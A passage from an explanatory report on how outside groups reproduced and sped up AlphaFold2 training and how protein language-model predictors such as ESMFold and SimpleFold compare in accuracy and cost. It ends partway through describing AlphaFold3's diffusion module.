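The shortcut weakens the evidence in two ways. First, OpenFold learned from a version of AlphaFold2 that had already been through self-distillation. This was a better teacher than DeepMind's final network had, and some of OpenFold's accuracy may come from it. Second, AlphaFold2 supplied most of OpenFold's training examples, so the close agreement between the two systems' predictions is less impressive than it would be if they had learned separately.

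The best clue to how much accuracy OpenFold gained from AlphaFold2's predictions comes from 15 short runs that the team trained on PDB structures alone, to see how much results vary by chance. After 10,000 steps, these runs scored between 0.848 and 0.881 on 180 CAMEO proteins, with a median of 0.868. The finished model scored 0.907 on the same proteins, but the gap of about 0.04 overstates the value of the predictions because the finished model also trained for more than seven times as many steps. Jumper and colleagues likewise found that AlphaFold2 reaches high accuracy from PDB data alone, although self-distillation "considerably improves" it.

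So a team without access to DeepMind's weights would very probably have come close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. To get closer, it could have trained its own preliminary network, as DeepMind did. That would have required a second run of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, or roughly another $100,000 and another seven weeks on the same 44 GPUs. The OpenFold team reasonably saved that money by downloading the free weights, so its experiment doesn't show whether the complete procedure works without them.

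## Other retrainings and the falling cost of training

OpenFold was the most thorough reproduction of AlphaFold2, but other groups were doing the same work, and one probably finished first. Two Chinese companies, DP Technology and Baidu, each trained DeepMind's network from scratch. David Baker's laboratory returned to its own design and improved it to match AlphaFold2's accuracy. Engineers also cut the main stage of training from a week to ten hours, although the total computing required fell much less.

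### Uni-Fold and the date of the first reproduction

DP Technology, a Beijing company that makes drug-design software, released the first version of Uni-Fold on 8 December 2021, a year after John Jumper's talk and less than five months after DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code. In project notes copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold*, the developers call it the first open-source project to reproduce AlphaFold2's training from scratch. OpenFold released its trained weights six months after Uni-Fold came out.

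DP Technology was quick partly because it rewrote little of the program. It kept DeepMind's JAX code, changed the network files slightly and wrote the missing training scripts, according to the list of changes in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold-jax* (2021). OpenFold's team translated the whole program into PyTorch.

The accuracy of this first version is less clear. The earliest score in those notes dates from 22 April 2022, when DP Technology reported an lDDT of 86 (out of 100, counting one carbon atom per residue) on the CASP14 targets, "slightly above AlphaFold v2.0". By then the company had moved to PyTorch as well. It released the new code on 1 August, and until then outsiders could use the model only through the company's web service.

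How long it took to reproduce AlphaFold2 therefore depends on how much evidence one wants. Public training code appeared 12 months after the talk, and a reported score as good as AlphaFold2's came after almost 17 months. OpenFold's weights and alignments, which let anyone check the claim, came after almost 19.

The August release also covered complexes. *Uni-Fold* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes retraining both AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold-Multimer, which nobody outside DeepMind had been able to retrain with public code. The team tested the retrained models on PDB structures that were released after the training cutoff and had no template more than 40% identical. Uni-Fold was about as accurate as AlphaFold2 on single chains, and its TM-score on complexes was about 2% higher than AlphaFold-Multimer's.

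Uni-Fold trained about 2.2 times as fast as AlphaFold2 on similar hardware, which would shorten DeepMind's 11 days to five. BestHub's *How Uni‑Fold + Alibaba PAI Boost Protein Structure Prediction* gives about four days. DP Technology released the code, the test structures and one set of weights each for single chains and complexes, under licences that allow commercial use. But the release included only a small demonstration set of training data, so anyone repeating the full run had to get the alignments elsewhere.

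### HelixFold

Baidu, the search engine company, followed in July 2022. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *HelixFold*, rewrote AlphaFold2 in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's machine learning framework, and trained it with DeepMind's mix of PDB structures and self-distillation examples. They compared it with AlphaFold2 on 87 domains from CASP14 and on 371 CAMEO proteins from September 2021 to February 2022. GDT_HA in the table is a stricter version of GDT_TS that halves the distance limits.

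| Test set | Measure | HelixFold | AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP14 | lDDT | 0.7932 | 0.8021 |
| CASP14 | GDT_HA | 0.7139 | 0.7175 |
| CAMEO | TM-score | 0.8885 | 0.8862 |
| CAMEO | GDT_TS | 0.8656 | 0.8676 |
| CAMEO | GDT_HA | 0.7436 | 0.7546 |

HelixFold scored slightly lower on four of these five measures. The largest gap, about one point, was on CAMEO's strict measure, so HelixFold may have been a little worse at fine detail. For most purposes the two were equally good.

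Baidu reported that training took 7.5 days on 128 A100 GPUs, or 23,188 GPU-hours. It released its training and prediction code and opened a web service.

Wang and colleagues also mention MindSPONGE, another project on the same problem, and in December 2022 *ManyFold* (Villegas-Morcillo, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) presented a trainable library from the London company InstaDeep. DP Technology consulted an early version of OpenFold for parts of its PyTorch code, so the groups' work was not fully independent. Still, three teams had written training programs in three different frameworks and reached about the same accuracy, so OpenFold's success was not a fluke. DeepMind's paper and prediction code were enough for a competent, well-funded team to reproduce the network.

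### RoseTTAFold2, a different network with the same accuracy

All these teams copied DeepMind's design, but Baker's laboratory had a practical reason to keep its own. It wanted to screen huge numbers of protein pairs for ones that bind to each other. Baek (2022) described a search through 4.3 million pairs of yeast proteins in *Protein structure prediction*, a talk at the CASP15 meeting. A small two-track version of RoseTTAFold took about 10 seconds for a pair with 1,000 residues in total, while AlphaFold2 took about 30 minutes. If every pair were that size, the search would take about 12,000 hours of computing with RoseTTAFold and more than two million with AlphaFold2. The group therefore used RoseTTAFold to narrow the list to 5,495 pairs and then ran AlphaFold2 on those, which left 1,505 likely to interact.

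By then the laboratory was working on RoseTTAFold2, which aimed for better accuracy as well as better screening. The preprint appeared in late May 2023. boboviz (2023), in *RosettaFold 2 released*, quoted part of its abstract on the laboratory's message board. The group took three ideas from AlphaFold2:

- **Frame-aligned point error.** The network learned from the same measure of structural error as AlphaFold2.
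- **Recycling during training.** The network practised refining its own earlier predictions.
- **Distillation.** The training data included structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted.

The group kept its three tracks and the SE(3)-equivariant Transformer that updates the coordinates. The version in Baek's talk used all three tracks from the start and ran them for 32 rounds instead of the original five. It then ran four rounds of refinement that accounted for chemical bonds and the forces between nearby atoms. The training data also included complexes, as well as pairs of proteins that do not bind, so that the network would learn not to predict binding between unrelated proteins.

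According to the preprint, RoseTTAFold2 was about as accurate as AlphaFold2 on single proteins and as AlphaFold-Multimer on complexes. It used neither triangle attention nor invariant point attention, two of the most distinctive parts of DeepMind's design. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the preprint provides the clearest date for a substantially different network matching DeepMind's accuracy. It appeared almost 30 months after Jumper's talk and almost two years after the first RoseTTAFold preprint.

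RoseTTAFold2 also helps explain why the first version fell short. Triangle attention, at least, turned out to be unnecessary, so the first version's weaker training and shallower network are more likely explanations. The group changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

RoseTTAFold2 depended more on DeepMind's work than the first RoseTTAFold had, because it drew on the full AlphaFold2 paper and on AlphaFold2's predictions. Its code and weights are public, and the update notes in uw-ipd's *GitHub repo for RoseTTAFold2* list fixes to the training code as late as May 2024.

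### Splitting one protein between processors

The usual way to speed up training is to add processors and give each one different examples from the batch. With AlphaFold2, this stops helping beyond 128 processors, because the batch has only 128 proteins and each processor already handles just one, which takes up nearly all its memory. Larger batches do not solve the problem, because training fails to converge above 256 proteins.

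Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FastFold*, got around the limit by dividing each protein between several GPUs. They used the fact that AlphaFold2 processes an alignment along its rows and its columns separately. Suppose that two GPUs share an alignment of 128 sequences and 256 positions:

1. Each GPU takes 64 complete rows. Attention along a row needs only that row, so the two can work separately.
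2. They exchange data until each has 128 complete columns.
3. Each GPU applies attention down its own columns, and then they swap back.

The GPUs do the same with the map of residue pairs. Each GPU keeps a full copy of the weights, and they split only the intermediate results, which are much larger. To avoid idle time, the program transfers data for one part of the network while it computes another.

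This allowed Cheng and colleagues to use 256 A100s for the main stage of training and 512 for fine-tuning. They calculated that a full run would take 67 hours, compared with 11 days for AlphaFold2, which was trained on Google's chips rather than A100s. For training on A100s, they estimated 8.4 days and 25,774 GPU-hours with OpenFold and 2.8 days and 20,738 GPU-hours with FastFold, a reduction of two thirds in time but only a fifth in computing.

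By Baidu's figures, using more GPUs cut HelixFold's training time from 7.5 days to 5.3 but raised the total from 23,188 GPU-hours to 40,063. At the same price per GPU-hour, the faster run would have cost 73% more.

### Fused operations and data stalls

To lower the total cost, the engineers had to use each GPU more efficiently. For each operation, a GPU normally reads data from memory and writes the result back. AlphaFold2 needs more than 150,000 operations for each training step, and many are so small that the GPU spends longer moving data than calculating. Cheng and colleagues found that matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best, took less than 15% of the time.

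Fusing operations means combining several into one, so that the GPU reads the data and writes the result only once. Baidu combined 14 small operations in the attention step and merged the network's 4,630 separate blocks of weights into a few large ones. On 128 GPUs, these two changes cut the time per training step from 13.1 seconds to 5.8. Since the number of GPUs stayed the same, the cost also fell by more than half relative to Baidu's unoptimised version.

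Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA went further in *ScaleFold*. One of the two joint first authors, Arkadiusz Nowaczynski, also co-authored the OpenFold paper. The team first investigated why splitting the computation for each protein across several GPUs sped up training so little. In the existing software, two GPUs per protein made training 1.42 times as fast, four made it 1.57 times as fast, and eight brought no gain.

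One cause was slow data loading. About 10% of batches took much longer than the rest to prepare, usually because the protein was long or had a large alignment. The standard loader delivers batches in a fixed order, so one slow batch can leave a GPU idle and make all the others wait. ScaleFold's loader delivers whichever batch is ready. If batch B needs seven seconds but the GPU is free after six, the GPU processes batch C, which is ready, and then B. This changes the order of the examples slightly, but Zhu and colleagues saw no sign that it harmed training.

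They also fused more operations, stored numbers with less precision, and recorded the GPU's instructions so it could replay them without waiting for the main processor. They moved accuracy checks to separate GPUs because these checks had grown from 22% to 43% of the total time as the training steps became faster.

### A shorter wait or a smaller bill

ScaleFold's published step times can be used to estimate how much GPU time the extra speed requires. The table assumes that DeepMind's main training stage of 10 million examples is run on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in 78,125 steps of 128 proteins each.

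| GPUs per protein | Seconds per step | Total GPUs | Time for main stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 128 | 39 hours | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 256 | 24 hours | 6,200 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 512 | 16 hours | 8,300 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1,024 | 14 hours | 14,400 |

ScaleFold uses the least computing when each protein is kept on one GPU. Splitting each protein across eight GPUs saves 25 hours but nearly triples the computing.

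Zhu and colleagues optimized the record-setting run for speed. They began with 1,056 H100 GPUs, then doubled the batch to 256 proteins and moved to 2,080 GPUs. They finished the main stage in under 10 hours, compared with DeepMind's seven days. This stage used at most 20,800 GPU-hours, close to DeepMind's 21,504 TPU core-hours, although an H100 is much more powerful than a TPUv3 core. It also needed more training examples, between 12 and 15 million instead of 10 million, because it ran for 50,000 to 60,000 steps, mostly with the larger batch.

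ScaleFold also reports a time of 7.51 minutes, but this is for a benchmark that starts from a partly trained network and stops at a lower accuracy, not for training AlphaFold2 in full. ScaleFold finished the benchmark about six times as fast as the reference program, using eight times as many GPUs.

Most of the totals for FastFold and HelixFold are also optimistic, because both teams calculated them by multiplying the measured time per step by the number of steps. For HelixFold, Baidu timed 100 steps of each stage. Using the same method for OpenFold, Cheng and colleagues estimated 25,774 GPU-hours and Wang and colleagues estimated 33,328, but the real run took about 50,000. The real run's third training phase, accuracy checks and data stalls probably account for some of the difference. Comparing projections with each other is fairer, and in those comparisons FastFold needed 20% fewer GPU-hours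 than OpenFold and HelixFold needed 30% fewer.

Even after training came to need less computation, many laboratories lacked the GPUs to train the network from scratch. *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* tested a new way of training it without access to as many GPUs as OpenFold had used. It started from OpenFold's free weights, which saved far more computation than faster training software could have, and trained each model on four A100s for about 12 days, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours.

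Engineers are still finding ways to cut training costs. *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* removes triangle attention from networks modelled on AlphaFold3 and reports a 34% lower training cost. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) keeps triangle attention but computes it faster, which cuts GPU time per step by 17 to 42% compared with OpenFold3's software. Although matching AlphaFold2 has become cheaper, keeping up with the newest systems now costs more. OpenFold3-preview 2 trained for 14 days on 256 H100s, according to *STORM* (2026). That is 86,016 GPU-hours, more than OpenFold needed and on faster chips.

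The table below lists the training runs by year. Hours on different chips are not equivalent. For example, the same unoptimised program ran 1.66 times as fast on an H100 as on an A100.

| System | Year | Processors | Training time | Processor-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 2020 | 128 TPUv3 cores | 11 days | 33,792 | One run; self-distillation needs two |
| RoseTTAFold | 2021 | 8 V100s | 4 weeks | 5,376 | Actual run; less accurate than AlphaFold2 |
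| FastFold | 2022 | 256, then 512 A100s | 2.8 days | 20,738 | Projected from step times |
| OpenFold | 2022 | 44 A100s | about 47 days | about 50,000 | Actual run |
| HelixFold | 2022 | 128 A100s | 7.5 days | 23,188 | Projected from step times |
| HelixFold, more GPUs | 2022 | 256, then 512 A100s | 5.3 days | 40,063 | Projected from step times |
| Uni-Fold | 2022 | Similar to AlphaFold2's | about 5 days | – | Implied by the 2.2-fold speed-up |
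| ScaleFold | 2024 | 1,056, then 2,080 H100s | under 10 hours | at most 20,800 | Actual run; main stage only |

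## ESMFold and prediction from a single sequence

Every system covered so far needs a multiple sequence alignment to predict well. In July 2022 a team at Meta posted ESMFold, which needs only the protein's own amino acid sequence. ESMFold was less accurate than AlphaFold2 but much faster, and the team used it to predict more than 600 million structures. ESMFold appeared almost 20 months after John Jumper's talk and a year after DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code.

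ESMFold can skip the alignment because its first stage is a protein language model, which Meta had already trained on tens of millions of natural sequences. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned how proteins fold or has mostly memorised the protein families that an alignment would have supplied.

### Learning by filling in hidden amino acids

To train a protein language model, researchers hide some of the amino acids in each sequence, typically 15%. The network assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at every hidden position, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct one. Training requires no known structures, so the network can learn from sequence databases, which are far larger than the PDB.

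Guessing hidden amino acids well depends on the same patterns that an alignment reveals. In the RoseTTAFold example, positions 12 and 60 always had opposite charges, with lysine at one and glutamate at the other. If position 60 is hidden during training, a network that has learned this link can predict it correctly every time from position 12, whereas a network that ignores position 12 can only guess between the two amino acids. Training on millions of sequences therefore favours weights that capture which positions vary together, and those positions often touch in the folded protein.

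AlphaFold2 searches for related protein sequences each time it makes a prediction. A protein language model has already processed many of these sequences in training and stores their patterns in its weights, so *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* describes it as a repository of protein information. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* notes that ESM-2, the language model behind ESMFold, was trained only on sequences but developed attention patterns that correspond to proteins' three-dimensional structures.

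Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/M) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here M is the number of hidden positions, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid at the ith position. If the model gave the correct amino acids at three hidden positions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely amino acids. A perfect model would score 1, and one that always gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would score 20.

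### Larger models and lower perplexity

Meta trained ESM-2 in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion weights. The training data included about 65 million different sequences from some 43 million clusters of related proteins, according to *GeoEPred*, a later paper on bacterial proteins that uses the 650-million-weight version.

On sequences held back from training, perplexity fell from about 10.5 for the smallest model to 6.4 for the largest. The structures Meta's team extracted from the models also improved, but the model size needed varied by protein. A model with 150 million weights was enough for the protein with PDB code 7QQA, while accuracy on the CASP14 target T1056 did not improve until the model had 15 billion. This is possibly because small models can store only the most common patterns, and larger ones can also store rarer ones.

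Perplexity also helps predict which proteins ESMFold will get right. *Language models of protein sequences at the scale of evolution enable accurate structure prediction* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022) first presented the system and described it as about as accurate as AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold on sequences with low perplexity. The revised preprint posted that October, *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022), left this condition out of its abstract and described prediction as up to 60 times faster "while maintaining resolution and accuracy". The test results support the earlier, more careful wording. *Science* published the final version on 17 March 2023.

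Another group has since tried to improve ESMFold's predictions by training its language model a little further on the single protein of interest before predicting the structure. The method, described in *One protein is all you need* (2024), needs only one GPU.

### From language model to structure

ESMFold predicts a structure in three stages:

1. **Language model.** ESM-2 processes the sequence and produces a list of numbers for each residue, which describes the residue in the context of the whole protein. ESMFold uses the version with 3 billion weights, although some later papers give the figure as 15 billion.
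2. **Folding module.** A stack of 48 blocks alternately updates the residue features and a map of residue pairs. This is a simplified version of the main part of AlphaFold2. It has no attention down the columns of an alignment, because there is only one sequence.
3. **Structure module.** As in AlphaFold2, this stage places the atoms in space. ESMFold then recycles the result three times and gives a pLDDT for each residue.

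Meta based the second and third stages on DeepMind's published design and built them partly with code from OpenFold. Most of the training data also came from AlphaFold2. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, Meta added about 13 million AlphaFold2 predictions with an average pLDDT above 70 to the experimental structures from the PDB. That is 48 times as many predicted structures as OpenFold used.

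The language model was Meta's own contribution, and Meta had begun working on protein language models before the AlphaFold2 paper came out. One of ESMFold's developers was Roshan Rao, whose MSA Transformer had given Baker's laboratory an idea for RoseTTAFold.

### How accurate it was

Apple researchers later compared ESMFold with its rivals while testing their own predictor in *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They used 183 CAMEO proteins from 2022 and 70 proteins from CASP14. The table shows TM-scores.

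| System | Input | CAMEO, mean | CASP14, mean | CASP14, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Alignment | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.907 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignment | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| ESMFold | One sequence | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.792 |
| OmegaFold | One sequence | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.773 |
| RoseTTAFold | Alignment | 0.780 | 0.654 | 0.678 |

ESMFold was 0.01 behind AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO proteins but 0.14 behind on the harder CASP14 proteins. Its median on CASP14 was well above its mean, so a minority of bad failures pulled the mean down. It beat the first RoseTTAFold on both sets. RoseTTAFold's CASP14 score is lower here than the 0.754 in the ColabFold comparison, which scored separate domains instead of whole chains. The table also includes an independent test of RoseTTAFold2, which matched AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO proteins but trailed it by 0.04 on CASP14.

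Networks designed for alignments do very badly without them. *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using supervised transformer protein language models* (Wang, Peng and Yang, 2022) reports average TM-scores of 0.35 for AlphaFold2 and 0.34 for RoseTTAFold on 77 CASP14 domains when each network received only one sequence. Both scores are too low for the right overall fold. The paper's own system, trRosettaX-Single, used an earlier Meta language model and reached about 0.5. ESMFold's 0.70 is twice AlphaFold2's single-sequence score, although the proteins are not exactly the same as in the table. ESM-2 evidently supplied much of the information that AlphaFold2 normally gets from an alignment.

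### Speed and the metagenomic atlas

ESMFold saves the most time by skipping the search for related sequences, but its network is also faster. On a V100 GPU, it predicts a protein of 384 residues in about 14 seconds, around six times as fast as one AlphaFold2 model. The speedup is about 60-fold for short chains and shrinks for long ones because ESMFold, like AlphaFold2, updates a map of every pair of residues. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) estimates that for proteins of several hundred residues, single-sequence methods often cut the running time to less than a third.

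Meta's team used this speed on metagenomic proteins, the kind in the environmental databases that ColabFold searches. In November 2022 it opened the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, with more than 617 million predicted structures. The predictions took about two weeks on some 2,000 GPUs:

2,000 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours = 672,000 GPU-hours

672,000 GPU-hours ÷ 617 million proteins ≈ 4 seconds per protein

ColabFold, which instead gained speed from a faster search, took about 98 seconds per protein, including the search, on the microbe used to test it. At that rate, the same 617 million predictions would have taken nearly 17 million GPU-hours, though the GPUs and protein lengths differed.

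Many of the atlas's predictions are poor. The team rated about 365 million (59%) as good, including more than 225 million (36% of the total) that it rated as highly confident. These ratings come from ESMFold's own pLDDT, and few of the proteins have an experimental structure to check against. Still, Lin and colleagues found millions of confident predictions that looked unlike any experimentally determined structure, which gave biologists new candidates to investigate.

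People outside the project could use ESMFold almost at once. Goddard (2022) announced in *ESMFold Protein Structure Prediction* on 9 November that users of ChimeraX, a popular program for viewing molecules, could send a sequence to the atlas's server and get a structure back. An update in March 2023 added another 150 million predictions to the atlas, according to GitCode's *esm*, a copy of the project's documentation. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the atlas's total as 772 million in March 2025.

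### OmegaFold and other single-sequence predictors

OmegaFold appeared on 22 July 2022, one day after ESMFold. Its developers at the start-up HeliXon trained their own language model, OmegaPLM, which has 670 million weights. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) explains that OmegaPLM produces features for single residues and for pairs of residues, and passes them to a network called Geoformer. Geoformer makes the pairwise features geometrically consistent before another module places the atoms. In Apple's comparison, OmegaFold was 0.05 behind ESMFold on the CAMEO proteins and about level with it on CASP14.

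Several groups besides Meta worked on predicting structures from single sequences. Mohammed AlQuraishi and his collaborators built RGN2, and Baidu attached a language model to parts of AlphaFold2's network to make HelixFold-Single. Baidu also trained it on AlphaFold2's predictions and reported competitive accuracy only for proteins with many known relatives. Meta took the approach furthest in the size of its language model and the number of proteins it predicted.

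### Do these models do without evolutionary information?

AlphaFold2 is weak on orphan proteins, which have few or no known relatives. A model that had learned general rules of folding from sequences should predict their structures well, but one that relied mostly on memorized families should also do poorly on them.

In *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022), Arne Elofsson, a structure-prediction researcher at Stockholm University, doubted that ESMFold and OmegaFold really work from a single sequence. He noted that both do much worse on orphans, proteins with no known relatives, and concluded that the language models "appear to memorise the MSA", the alignment of a protein's sequence with those of its relatives. On this account, ESMFold still uses information about a protein's relatives, but gets it from its weights instead of from a database.

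Both language-model methods and AlphaFold2 lose accuracy on orphans, so the practical question is which does better on these proteins. CASP15 gave the first blind evidence in 2022. Two groups entered using only language models, and the better of them, ESM-single-sequence, came 74th of 118. In the official assessment, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) judged that such methods could not yet compete with those that used alignments. They also found no sign of the advantage that the methods' developers had claimed for proteins with few relatives.

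ESMFold was better for everyday use than its ranking suggests. Most groups predicted most targets well, so the hardest ones largely decided the ranking. Many of the best groups ran AlphaFold2 with larger or more varied alignments, which particularly helped with proteins that had few relatives. Simpkin and colleagues found that predictions from language-model methods, with suitable editing, were good enough to help solve most of the crystal structures in the contest.

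*The transformative power of transformers in protein structure prediction* (Moussad, Roche and Bhattacharya, 2023) compares the public versions of four systems, run on 69 CASP15 targets after the contest. AlphaFold2 had an average GDT_TS of 73.1 and ESMFold 61.6. AlphaFold2 won on nearly 80% of the targets, while ESMFold beat the first RoseTTAFold on more than 80%. But RoseTTAFold got the overall fold right in just over 70% of cases, more often than ESMFold did. ESMFold therefore seems to have been more precise than RoseTTAFold when it succeeded, but more likely to fail completely.

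Two of the targets show how much the result depends on the protein:

| Target | Description | AlphaFold2 | ESMFold | OmegaFold | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1119 | Small, made of helices | above 90 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 90 or below |
| T1179 | More complicated fold | 78.3 | below 11 | below 11 | 36.7 |

Scores below 11 are no better than random. The language-model methods also more often produced physically unrealistic local arrangements of atoms. Moussad and colleagues asked whether these methods had removed the need for evolutionary information and answered "Probably not yet".

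The language models did better in a larger, more recent test. Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček (2026), in *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, compared three systems on 1,337 protein chains added to the PDB between July 2022 and July 2024. They counted a prediction as poor if it met any of four criteria, such as a TM-score below 0.5 or an average pLDDT below 70.

| System | Median TM-score | Median GDT_TS | Poor predictions |
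|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.96 | 94 | 8.9% |
| ESMFold | 0.95 | 90 | 13.0% |
| OmegaFold | 0.93 | 89 | 16.8% |

ESMFold and OmegaFold were 10 to 30 times faster than AlphaFold2. For a typical protein, the loss of accuracy is small enough to accept, but ESMFold produced nearly 50% more poor predictions than AlphaFold2. The researchers therefore trained a separate program to predict when AlphaFold2 is worth the extra time.

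The test proteins were easier than CASP's. None had more than 400 residues, and many probably had close relatives in the systems' training data, although all were newer than that data. The researchers also ran AlphaFold2 with its smaller set of sequence databases, which may have lowered its scores slightly.

Hýsková and her co-authors looked separately at proteins with no entry in Pfam, a catalogue of protein families. According to their abstract, AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold were all less accurate on these proteins, but in their detailed results only AlphaFold2 did worse, while the other two did about as well as on other proteins. The detailed results, if right, would support the idea that language models learn something general, though a missing Pfam entry is only a rough sign that a protein has no relatives. AlphaFold2 was clearly better on several families of viral proteins, including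 those of coronaviruses.

The best evidence that language models can do more than recall a protein family comes from designed proteins, which have no natural relatives. On 102 of them, ESMFold and OmegaFold made smaller errors than on natural proteins, whereas AlphaFold2's TM-scores were lower than on natural ones. Earlier, trRosettaX-Single had averaged a TM-score of 0.77 on 101 designed proteins, close to AlphaFold2's score. But designers tend to favour stable, regular shapes built from standard pieces, so these proteins may be easier to predict. T1119, where both language-model systems scored above 98, was also small and simple.

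The tests suggest that language models learn both general local patterns and the histories of particular protein families. The local patterns are enough for many small or designed proteins, but complicated natural folds seem to require family information, which a model cannot supply for a family that was barely represented in its training data. ESMFold predicted structures without an alignment, but its training still depended on the sequence collections that alignments are built from.

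Alignment-based systems have kept their lead in blind tests. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that deep learning, particularly variants of AlphaFold, dominates most areas of the contest.

### What became of Meta's team

Meta disbanded the team in 2023, within months of the *Science* paper. Alexander Rives, who had led the research, founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, with several colleagues to continue it. In November 2025 its team joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

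In 2024 EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a language model trained to fill in hidden parts of a protein's structure and function as well as its sequence. It is mainly for designing proteins, and in Apple's comparison it predicted structures less accurately than ESMFold, with average TM-scores of 0.746 on the CAMEO proteins and 0.534 on CASP14. The larger versions may do better, but only the smallest has public weights.

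ESM-2 and ESMFold are still in use. *GeoEPred* uses both, without further training, to help identify proteins that bacteria release into other cells. Apple used ESM-2 as the first stage of its own predictor.

### SimpleFold

Apple released SimpleFold in September 2025 to test whether a structure predictor needs the specialised parts that AlphaFold2 introduced. Apart from ESM-2, it consists almost entirely of standard transformer blocks, the attention-based units also used in text and image generators. It uses no alignment, map of residue pairs or triangle operations. Instead of using equivariant layers, it learns from randomly rotated copies of each structure that a protein's orientation does not matter.

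SimpleFold uses flow matching, a method from image generation. During training, the program mixes each atom's true position x with a random position ε:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The atom's position is pure noise at t = 0 and correct at t = 1. The network learns to predict the velocity, x − ε, that would carry the atom from its random position to its correct one. For example, if an atom starts at 2 on one axis and belongs at 10, its velocity is 8, and at t = 0.25 it has reached 4. To predict a new structure, SimpleFold scatters the atoms at random and moves them in many small steps, guided by ESM-2's description of the sequence.

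The largest version, with 3 billion weights, had an average TM-score of 0.837 on the CAMEO proteins, or 97% of AlphaFold2's score. On CASP14 it scored 0.720, which is 85% of AlphaFold2's score and slightly more than ESMFold's 0.701. The smallest version, with 100 million weights, scored 0.803 on CAMEO and 0.611 on CASP14. All the versions can run on a laptop. Accuracy rose with size, especially on CASP14, but the largest version also trained on about four times as much data as the others, so its gain may not come from size alone.

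Because SimpleFold starts from random noise, it can produce several different structures for one protein, which helps with modelling proteins that move. Wang and colleagues at Apple compared the variation in its predictions with that in physical simulations and found a correlation of 0.44, against 0.10 for AlphaFold2.

SimpleFold does without most of AlphaFold2's design but relies heavily on its predictions. The largest version trained on these structures:

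| Source | Structures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | about 160,000 | Experiments |
| Swiss-Prot, a curated catalogue of proteins | about 270,000 | Predicted by AlphaFold2 |
| AlphaFold database and ESM atlas combined | 8.6 million | Predicted by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold |

Experimental structures make up less than 2% of SimpleFold's training examples. Nearly all the rest trace back to AlphaFold2, either directly or through ESMFold, which had itself learned from AlphaFold2. SimpleFold shows that a much simpler network can come close to AlphaFold2 on many proteins when it has millions of good predictions to learn from. Apple did not test whether the same network could learn to predict structures from the PDB alone, as DeepMind's first AlphaFold2 network had to.

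## AlphaFold3 and the open models that followed it

DeepMind published a successor, AlphaFold3, on 8 May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. AlphaFold3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and many drugs. This time DeepMind published its method but held back the code for six months, and it still doesn't let companies use the weights. Rival models appeared within four months anyway, but they took almost two years to match AlphaFold3 on antibodies. By then Isomorphic Labs had a stronger system and kept its design secret.

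### Predicting a protein together with its partners

Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind in a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold2 could predict the protein's structure but not the ligand's position in it, so drug designers needed docking software, which tries the ligand in many positions on a structure that usually stays rigid. AlphaFold3 predicts both at once, an approach called co-folding, so the protein's shape can adapt to the ligand. It also handles DNA, RNA, ions and chemically modified residues, as *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* describes.

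Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reported in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than docking programs on ligands, specialised predictors on DNA and RNA, and AlphaFold-Multimer on antibodies. On PoseBusters, a standard docking test, it placed more than 75% of ligands within 2 Å of their real positions.

A prediction has three stages:

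1. The program divides the input into tokens. Each amino acid is one token, and so is each nucleotide (the unit of DNA and RNA). In a drug, every atom is a token.
2. The network builds a map of the relations between all pairs of tokens. A small module adds information from the multiple sequence alignment. A larger one, the Pairformer, then refines the map without carrying the whole alignment along, as AlphaFold2 had done.
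3. A diffusion module uses the map to place the atoms.

Diffusion resembles the flow matching that SimpleFold later used. During training, the program shifts every atom in a real structure by a random amount. The typical size of the shift is the noise level, σ. The network learns to estimate the original positions from the shifted ones and the map. When σ is small, the network has to get details such as bond lengths right, and when σ is large, it has to work out the overall arrangement.

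To predict a new structure, AlphaFold3 starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in about 200 steps. At each step the network estimates an atom's true position, D, and the program moves the atom part of the way there from its current position, x:

x_new = D + (σ_new / σ) × (x − D)

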